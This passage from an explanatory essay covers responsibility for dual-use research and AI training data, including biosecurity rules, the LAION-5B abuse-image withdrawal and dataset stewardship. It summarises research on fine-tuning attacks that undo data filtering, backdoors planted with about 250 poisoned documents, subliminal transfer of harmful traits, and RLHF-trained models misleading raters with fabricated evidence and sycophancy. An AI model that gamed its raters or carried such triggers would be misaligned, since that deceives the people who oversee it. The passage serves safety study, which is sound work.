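Compensation is a poor remedy for an epidemic because there may be too many victims for anyone to pay, and nobody can take back the published information that helped cause it. Biologists have therefore tried to decide in advance which experiments to do and which results to share. Their rules concern dual-use research, which is research done for good ends whose results others could readily use to cause serious harm.

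Since most biology is dual-use to some degree, the American government in 2012 singled out "dual use research of concern". A study fell into this class if it could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, materials or technology that someone could directly misapply, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture or national security. The test of reasonable expectation resembles foreseeability in negligence law, but the word "directly" makes the class much narrower by excluding general advances in laboratory technique, which may also help an attacker.

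### From Asilomar to the bird flu papers

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health then issued laboratory guidelines that are still in force, though its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement.

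Asilomar dealt with accidents, but deliberate misuse became the main worry in 2011, when two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass between mammals. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such experiments until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. By then the board had changed its mind and agreed to the publication of revised versions of the papers, and both journals had published them in full.

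Some scientists and health officials had good reasons to see the missing details, but nobody had a working system for sharing them with only those people. The board had also come in late, after the teams had finished the experiments and begun to talk about the results. Later American policies moved the review earlier. Funding agencies began checking their own projects in 2012, a 2014 policy required universities to review theirs, and 2017 guidance added a review before funding for work likely to create germs that could cause a pandemic.

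A 2024 policy merged these rules and, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), extended special review to more experiments. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but it never took effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed without a new policy. The replacement came more than ten months late.

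### What American policy requires in 2026

On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society. Work that only might have such a result can go ahead if reviewers are satisfied that it will not. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of germs, but the new policy covers any biological agent.

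| Stage | Who checks | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying for money | The lead researcher, with a panel at the institution | The researcher declares in writing whether the work is, or might be, prohibited; if it might be, they weigh its risks and benefits |
| Before an award | The funding agency and one independent federal panel | The panel studies a plan for limiting the risks, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency |
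| During the work | The researcher continuously, the institution's panel at least once a year | If the work may have become prohibited, the researcher stops at once and reports it within 24 hours |
| Publication | Journals, if they choose | Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual |

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who lie to obtain federal money. The federal panel can audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that they had nothing to report.

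The policy does not restrict most computational work. Researchers may build biological models, or use them to design new agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Much of the system is unfinished. According to *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, NIH has yet to issue its instructions, and the projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous are still paused.

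### Publication norms in AI

AI researchers have adopted some of this practice without the sanctions. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It first released only the smallest of the four versions because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it.

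OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 could work only while others were unable to build the same thing. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had also kept its training data private, but had described in its paper how it chose the web pages. The graduates followed that description and published their own version of the dataset.

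In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI companies and charities, published recommendations for handling risky research. It asked researchers to discuss possible consequences in their papers, research managers to review projects early, and conferences to set up a separate review for risky work. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had begun in 2020 to ask authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, and it later moved the question into a checklist. Its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The strongest penalty is rejection, which often comes after the authors have put the paper and its code online. The advisory board faced the same timing problem over bird flu.

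American biosecurity policy relies heavily on funders. A university that loses federal grants for five years over a violation may have to close laboratories that had no part in it, so it has a strong reason to watch its staff. Large AI companies pay for their own research and have no comparable funder. Among upstream contributors, dataset curators are most like universities, because many depend on grants. A foundation could refuse to pay for a dataset until someone outside the project had checked it for hazardous material.

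Voluntary restraint also works better in a small field. Only a few dozen flu researchers had to agree to the pause of 2012, and they knew one another. Suppose that each group holding a dangerous result has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If five groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With a hundred groups, it is over 99%. Real groups do not decide independently, since they read the same arguments and copy one another. But so many people can train or modify a language model that a norm needs more than goodwill to support it.

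The differences are greatest after publication. A reader of the bird flu papers still needed a secure laboratory, the right materials and skills that scientists mostly learn at the bench, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has a working tool. A fraudster then has almost nothing left to do, but someone misusing a biological model still has to do the laboratory work and get past controls on materials. American researchers with federal money, for instance, will have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The developer of a biological model can therefore rely on some later barriers, but only after checking that they exist.

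### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

A dataset curator can follow the same norm by leaving dangerous material out. The best-known example is Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It learned to predict the next letter in genetic sequences, much as a language model predicts the next word. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that it trained on about 9 trillion letters from every domain of life. Its makers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, fungi and animals, and therefore humans. As intended, Evo 2 was worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them.

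The gap is fairly easy to fill, because many of the missing sequences are in public databases. In 2025 a team led by James Black fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at modelling viruses it had not seen, and gained a slight ability to predict one dangerous property in a virus outside the examples, scoring 0.6 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes similar tests on a smaller version of Evo 2. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability, and even before fine-tuning, simple classifiers could extract relevant information from the model's internal activity.

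Excluding dangerous data still has some value when an attacker can partly recover the lost ability, because the recovery takes time and skill. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measured the compute needed for recovery in protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Some of the models were trained without any viral proteins or their relatives, while the training data for others left out only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Recovery took more compute in larger models. This is encouraging for developers of large models, though part of the increase is expected because each training step takes more compute in a larger model.

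Other teams have chosen differently. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model of viral proteins whose developers considered the danger and decided to include human viruses. Only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect people, and they judged the pandemic risk to be low. They may well be right about their own model. But leaving out dangerous data protects people less when another team publishes a capable model trained on it, so curators need to coordinate with each other as well as withhold data.

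### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of filtering a language model's training data. The team, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether a model never trained on hazardous biology would be harder to corrupt than one that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it.

The team filtered the data in two stages. A program first searched for technical terms taken from 24,453 biology papers and cleared any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the collection. A small language model then separated hazardous documents from ordinary biology in the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with different degrees of filtering.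 The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the first had flagged.

To measure what the models knew, the team used questions about harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know. A model could score 46% on the standard set by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a separate test made the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that separate test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

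The team then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the other safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge.

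When given a passage containing the answer, filtered models answered about as readily as unfiltered ones. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passages gains less from the model. The models were also small and far from the best of their size, and multiple-choice answers are a rough guide to what someone could do in a laboratory.

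*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of one run of the fine-tuning attack at about $50. The text was more expensive. The attackers used a collection from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. A developer's filter therefore protects less if somebody else publishes a convenient collection of what it removed.

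The team therefore kept the removed documents private. This protects less than it might, because the team published its filtering code and started from a public web collection, so others could recreate much of what it withheld, as with GPT-2's training data. The original run took a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, so repeating it at $5 per chip-hour would cost about $14,400. The recovered documents would include much harmless biology. But other researchers could not have checked the work if the team had not published its code and source.

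O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, the charity in the invented case could do little about either version by filtering, because neither persuasive writing nor overstepping instructions depends on a few documents.

### Grading data by risk

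Nobody can withdraw the viral sequences that are already public, so some biologists want rules for data that laboratories have yet to produce. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose such rules in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which followed a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary where more than 100 researchers backed controls on data. Bloomfield and Berke (2026) give a technical version of the plan in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type would help a model acquire dangerous abilities and proposing restrictions for each level.

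The levels are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which require few precautions for a harmless yeast and many for a deadly virus. Most data would stay open, with about 1% restricted according to *Bioinfohazards*, Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the plan's proponents. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the plan with a proposal from the security organisation NTI to grade access to biological AI tools rather than data. The two could work together, since an open-weight model can pass on much of what its training data contained.

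Such levels would be useful to a curator who collects other people's data, because somebody with the right expertise would already have judged the hazard. The charity, which has no virologist, could decline to collect anything above the lowest level, as long as the label stayed attached to the file. Licence terms often get separated from their files. The levels would not help with a hazardous collection assembled from individually harmless documents.

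### The cost to defensive research

People who develop vaccines and treatments often need the same data as an attacker. Any restriction slows them because they ask permission, while an attacker may find a leaked copy. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents an AI model for virology, lists biosafety among the problems that have held such models back. Even work on detection can be withheld from the public. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a way to screen mixed genetic samples, but its makers share the code and data only with people they have vetted.

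The 2025 US funding pause gives the objection some weight. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a report carried by the Chinese site Huxiu, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but warned that the new policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

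These complaints concern bans on experiments, which stop everyone. Graded access to data is milder, because a vaccine researcher can still apply. How much it hinders research depends on how long the application takes. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the obvious test case. Chinese scientists posted the new virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Waiting 30 days for a review, the time the American funding policy allows in urgent cases, would have been disastrous. Any graded system therefore needs an emergency exception, and preferably a list of laboratories approved in advance.

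Withholding is easiest to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic, the data are hard to find elsewhere, and defenders have a quick way to get them. New laboratory measurements showing what makes a pathogen more dangerous could meet all three conditions. The charity's scam scripts don't meet the first two, because fraud is serious but not catastrophic and similar scripts are all over the web. They meet the third only if the charity arranges access for defenders such as banks, which need examples to train scam-detection software. The charity could reasonably remove the scripts from its general dataset and give them to people who build such software.

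## Dataset curators: documentation, screening, correction and withdrawal

A curator who knows that certain data are dangerous can leave them out, as the makers of Evo 2 did with human viruses. A curator who gathers billions of pages or pictures from the web has a different problem, because nobody can look at more than a tiny fraction of them before publication. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, argue that curators should therefore go on looking after a dataset once it is public. The usual name for this continuing duty is stewardship, and it has four parts:

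- documentation: telling users what the dataset contains, where it came from and what it is unfit for;
- screening: searching it for illegal, dangerous or planted material, before release and again as search tools improve;
- correction: answering reports of problems and issuing a repaired version;
- withdrawal: ending the dataset's use when repair is not enough.

The duty has to continue partly because a dataset's uses change. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from 2007, tests whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. In 2010 the best program was right 84.5% of the time, and few companies had any use for it. By 2021 the figure was 99.9%. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014, and 41 of the 49 from after 2016. The website did not warn until 2019 that the photographs were not diverse enough to show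 that a product worked. The curators could hardly have foreseen this market in 2007, but by 2016 they could have seen it from the results on their own website. Peng and colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility because someone who did nothing wrong at the start may still be the person best placed to prevent harm later.

### How LAION built its dataset

The best-documented failure of stewardship concerns LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022 with money from Hugging Face and the AI company Stability AI. LAION wanted to give outside researchers something like the private collections of OpenAI and Google. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how its volunteers made it:

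1. Software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with "alt text", the short description that a screen reader speaks aloud to blind users.
2. It downloaded each picture and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well the picture matched its description.
3. It dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.
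4. Other programs estimated how likely each remaining picture was to be pornographic or to carry a watermark.
5. LAION published 5.85 billion links with their captions and scores. It did not publish the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original websites.

LAION also used CLIP to remove illegal images, but it kept and labeled legal pornography and other disturbing material so that safety researchers could study it. People checked very little of the result. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculate that viewing every image at one per second during working hours would take 781 years. LAION's choice of CLIP threshold, made to get well-matched captions, determined much of what the dataset contained. Buschek and Thorp found that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs.

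### What LAION could have foreseen

LAION knew before the release that its data might include images of child sexual abuse. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how it dealt with illegal material. Its lead engineer replied that the team had tried to remove such things but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023).

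*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, October 2021) examined LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. Searches for innocent words returned pornography and images of rape. Of 34,516 entries with the word "desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, 34% also had a sexual term in the caption or link. LAION's filter had rated 79% of those entries as unlikely to be explicit. The list of sexual terms was crude, since it included "hot" and "adult", but the result was still a good reason to distrust the filter. The paper also warned that datasets made in this way pick up illegal images of sexual abuse. LAION improved its labels in response, then published LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large.

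This kind of harm was therefore foreseeable, and whether LAION was careless depends on what it could have done to prevent it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images. A computer can compare hashes without anyone seeing a picture, and LAION had to download every picture anyway. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, who led the later Stanford investigation, said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image this way if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

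This would have been easy only with such an organisation's help. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching service, accepts about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken

5.85 billion ÷ 5 ≈ 1.17 billion seconds,

or 37 years. Checking the 3% of pictures that LAION's own classifier marked as explicit would have taken about 13 months. With a hash list on its own computers, LAION could have checked everything much faster, as it eventually did. An unknown group of volunteers might not have got a list in 2021 just by asking, but Thiel saw no sign that LAION had consulted child-safety experts when it built its filters.

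The University of Washington told LAION's team that the project did not need ethical review, because the data were public and the team did not interact with the people in the pictures. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, found no serious problem. These opinions reduce LAION's share of the blame for the release, but they don't excuse its slowness afterwards. In August 2022 someone reported an entry on Hugging Face whose caption suggested child abuse. According to 404 Media, one of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and the entry was now gone.

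### The search, the withdrawal and the repair

American law generally does not let researchers look at abuse images, even to count them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that did not require the researchers to view it. The Stanford team sent PhotoDNA the links that LAION's classifier had rated most explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, checked the matches. The team then looked for and tested entries similar to the confirmed ones. It also used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list, and compared exact hashes with an American database.

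The search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links the team tried were already dead, so earlier users of the dataset had probably downloaded more such images.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the findings, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months (LAION 2024). The complaint is fair, because researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the software's maker before the public, and a warning here would have let LAION take the links offline sooner.

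If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. So when it released the repaired Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, it removed 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, about one in 2.6 million, along with some 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

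LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and thinks more than half of those links were already dead. But the figure covers only images that its partners had listed by July 2024, so it leaves out any that nobody had catalogued. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found.

### The models already trained

Withdrawing and repairing LAION-5B did not change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, was trained on parts of the dataset, and Thiel estimated that thousands of other models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of the model for download. Almost a year later, a case study by Thorn for the Partnership on AI (2024) reported that offenders on the dark web still preferred models based on it to any other way of making abuse images.

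Better screening by LAION might not have stopped the model from generating abuse images. The model was trained on a great deal of legal pornography and on ordinary pictures of children, and it could combine the two. The Stanford report said that the real abuse images probably influenced the model's output too, but not necessarily by much. Removing them would still have been right, because victims have a strong interest in nobody copying or training on pictures of their abuse. But to prevent the model from making new abuse images, its developers would have had to leave out either the pornography or the pictures of children, which LAION's labels would have helped them do. Stability AI told 404 Media that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5 and that Stability's own models were trained on a filtered subset.

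### What datasheets can prevent

LAION-5B did have documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with answers to a standard set of questions, much as an electronic component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The questions cover why the curators made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, how they will distribute it and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues want people rather than software to write the answers, and they want curators to read the questions before collecting data. A curator who will have to say whether the people in the pictures consented may decide to collect different pictures. When the team tested the questions at two technology companies, staff tended to skip a separate section on law and ethics, so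 the team moved those questions into the other sections.

LAION's datasheet answers 59 numbered questions, often frankly. In it, LAION admits that the dataset contains sexually explicit and abusive material, and says that nobody should put a model trained on the uncurated data into production. But LAION weakened that warning by licensing the dataset for commercial use and by presenting Stable Diffusion as one of the dataset's successes in the paper announcing it. LAION also published a subset of attractive pictures, which the image company Midjourney used to make its results more appealing, according to Buschek and Thorp. The datasheet says LAION-5B "will not be updated", though LAION would remove particular entries on request.

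Datasheets mainly help careful users. The Google researchers who trained the first version of the image model Imagen partly on LAION-400M audited that dataset, found pornography and racist slurs, and never released the model. A fraudster will not read a datasheet, and a company in a hurry may not. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains and that curators cannot anticipate every misuse. A datasheet records only what its curators know, and LAION did not know which of its links led to abuse images. Gebru and colleagues also mention that honest answers may expose a curator to legal risk, which can discourage disclosure just as lawsuits can discourage developers from testing for safety.

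### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

LAION explained why it was withdrawing its dataset, but the curators in two cases studied by Peng and colleagues explained very little. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people. They were supposedly celebrities, but some were people who merely had to be visible online for their work. DukeMTMC was surveillance video of people on Duke University's campus. Both datasets disappeared from their official websites in April 2019 after critics objected to how the curators had collected the data and how others were using them.

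The team read 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them. In 2020, the year after the withdrawal, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times in a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, which suggests totals of roughly 270 and 370. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public archives, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it. These are minimum figures, because nobody has a complete list of derivatives and companies seldom publish what they use.

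Most of the continued use came through derived datasets. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets, and called the removal "only a cosmetic response". Some people reused withdrawn data with good intentions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that researchers built two datasets for studying fairness from MS-Celeb-1M.

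Use may have declined since then. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count. However, a search by name misses projects that don't mention the dataset. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), two leading computer-vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted data.

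The silence of the curators made matters worse. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed the website "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not on any official page. Both licences disappeared along with the websites, so people with copies could no longer easily check what they had agreed to. A proper withdrawal would include:

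- a permanent public notice that names the dataset, gives the reason and tells people to stop using it;
- the old datasheet and licence, still available at the same address;
- messages to the sites that host copies and to the makers of known derivatives;
- a safe way to clean existing copies, if cleaning is enough;
- advice about models that have already trained on the data;
- a secure copy for investigators, where the law allows one.

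Curators can tell users about a withdrawal only if they know who has the data, so they have to prepare for one before they publish. LAION now asks researchers for their affiliation before they download Re-LAION-5B, which it did not do for the original LAION-5B. For riskier data, Peng and colleagues suggest that curators decide on each access request individually and require permission for new kinds of derivatives.

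All this takes work, and dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their field already undervalues what they do. Collecting data from the web is cheap mainly because curators leave this work out. Birhane and colleagues quote LAION's estimate that $5,000 would pay for at least another billion entries, so 5.85 billion would cost at most about $29,000. Screening them properly would cost far more. A charity can't afford everything that Microsoft can, but it can publish a smaller dataset, give access only to researchers it has checked, or ask its sponsors to pay for screening. Answering its email takes very little work. In the invented case, the charity should have looked into the warning about scam scripts within days, issued a corrected version of the dataset and, if it knew that the company was using the data, told the company.

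### Planted documents and inherited traits

Curators must also guard against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data. LAION-5B was vulnerable because it consisted of links, and the picture behind a link can change after the curator has checked it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses listed in such datasets and put new pictures there. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for $60. LAION responded by computing a hash for every picture in LAION-5B, so that users could reject any file that had changed. A year later it used the same hashes to find the abuse images.

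Text datasets have a similar weakness. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour in a language model, which produced gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large datasets safer. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 is 0.000025%. The experiment did not show that more dangerous behaviours are equally easy to plant, or that they would survive a developer's later safety training, but the charity can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

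If a planted document made the agent in version B delete records, that would be misuse by the attacker but misalignment for the model's maker and user. The stranger would be unlikely to find the attacker.

Sometimes even reading every line of a dataset won't reveal the source of a trait that a model learns from it. In July 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A similar experiment passed on harmful tendencies, even after the team had removed numbers with sinister associations.

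The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. The team's explanation is that models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training, so training one to imitate another on any task makes it more like the other in general. The risk is therefore highest for a developer that trains new models on the output of closely related ones, and much lower for a charity whose web pages come from many people and many models.

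Screening cannot prevent subliminal learning, because nothing in the text looks wrong. A curator can only tell users where the text came from. The duty to document should therefore include recording each item's origin (provenance) and letting users verify that they have the same files the curator checked (integrity). For machine-made data, the record should name the model that wrote it and any known faults in that model. A curator of web text often can't tell which pages a machine wrote, and should say so rather than guess.

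Poor records can cause harm even when nobody attacks the dataset. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes health datasets of unknown origin that researchers had used to build models for predicting disease. Papers based on the datasets gave different accounts of where the data came from, and one journal has retracted three of those papers.

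### The penalty for openness

LAION had to withdraw its dataset because outsiders were able to search it. Thiel told Hendrix that the study was possible only because the data were open, and that closed datasets probably have the same problem to varying degrees. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training data. Salvaggio (2024) reports in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* that within two weeks of the Stanford report, several websites had shut down their tools for exploring LAION-5B, so artists could no longer check whether it included their work. A company that saw this might well decide to keep its own data secret.

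This is a good objection to rules that burden only the curators who publish, but it does not justify failing to screen, since the children in the pictures are wronged equally whether the dataset is open or closed. Closed developers should have to check their data against the same lists and let independent auditors confirm it. Some laws now make developers publish summaries of their training data, but a summary would never reveal 2,236 links among billions. Regulators could also make it less risky to publish datasets by accepting that a curator took reasonable care if it used current hash lists, published its methods and dealt quickly with reports.

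Even under equal rules, a curator who publishes a dataset would have more reason to screen it first, because the curator can't delete other people's copies. LAION could only ask people who had downloaded its dataset to delete it. A company that keeps its dataset and model on its own servers can delete a bad file, retrain the model, and block requests for illegal pictures in the meantime.

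## Data labelers, labelling firms and builders of training environments

Unlike the web pages a curator collects, labels are made only when a developer orders them. The developer decides what a good answer looks like and writes instructions, a labelling firm finds workers to follow them, and each worker judges one example after another. Some firms also build simulated tasks for AI agents to practise on.

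*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT and then took a job with the labelling firm Mercor. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer and joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and lists of what made an answer good. Her managers called the customer "the client" and never said what the project was for. Work stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that the project was over.

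| Contributor | Knows | Controls | Gains | Can correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The example on the screen; often neither the client nor the purpose | Their own answers, within the instructions | Wages, often with no promise of more work | Nothing, once the work has gone in |
| Labelling firm | The client, and as much about the purpose as it insists on hearing | Whom it hires, how long they get, what it checks | A margin on their work | Can warn the client and redo a bad batch |
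| Environment builder | Its customers, but not always how they use the tasks | The simulated software and the scoring | The price of the tasks | Can repair a task and warn every buyer |
| Developer | What the labels are for and how the trained model behaves | The instructions, the choice of raters, the training | Most of the income from the model | Can retrain, at least before release |

The firms and the developer can foresee and prevent far more than a worker can, so most of the duties fall on them. The money is also unevenly divided. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers who help train AI are still underpaid.

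### How ratings become behaviour

Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), commonly assumes that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the rewards for the two answers.

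Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct the user. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can magnify such a gap. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. With β = 5, the odds rise about 7.6 times, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. A model that used to agree only 1% of the time changes less, and now agrees about 7% of the time.

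Raters may also reward wrong answers because they can't spot the mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. They paid 35 people from the freelance site Upwork to judge answers about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs, with bonuses for judging correctly. Each group saw answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the passages, with one of the reward models, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. After RLHF, the models were better at inventing plausible evidence and at writing tangled programs that passed the raters' simple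 tests.

The raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed. But the researchers gave them only three minutes, and a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A developer that sets a similar limit can't fairly blame its labelers for missing errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models misled people far less often.

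Newer evidence suggests that how much people prefer flattery depends on whom the developer asks and how. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three public collections of human preferences. Crowdworkers in one collection preferred the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 points among users of the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in a collection that sampled people from five countries to study their values. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection leaned slightly against it.

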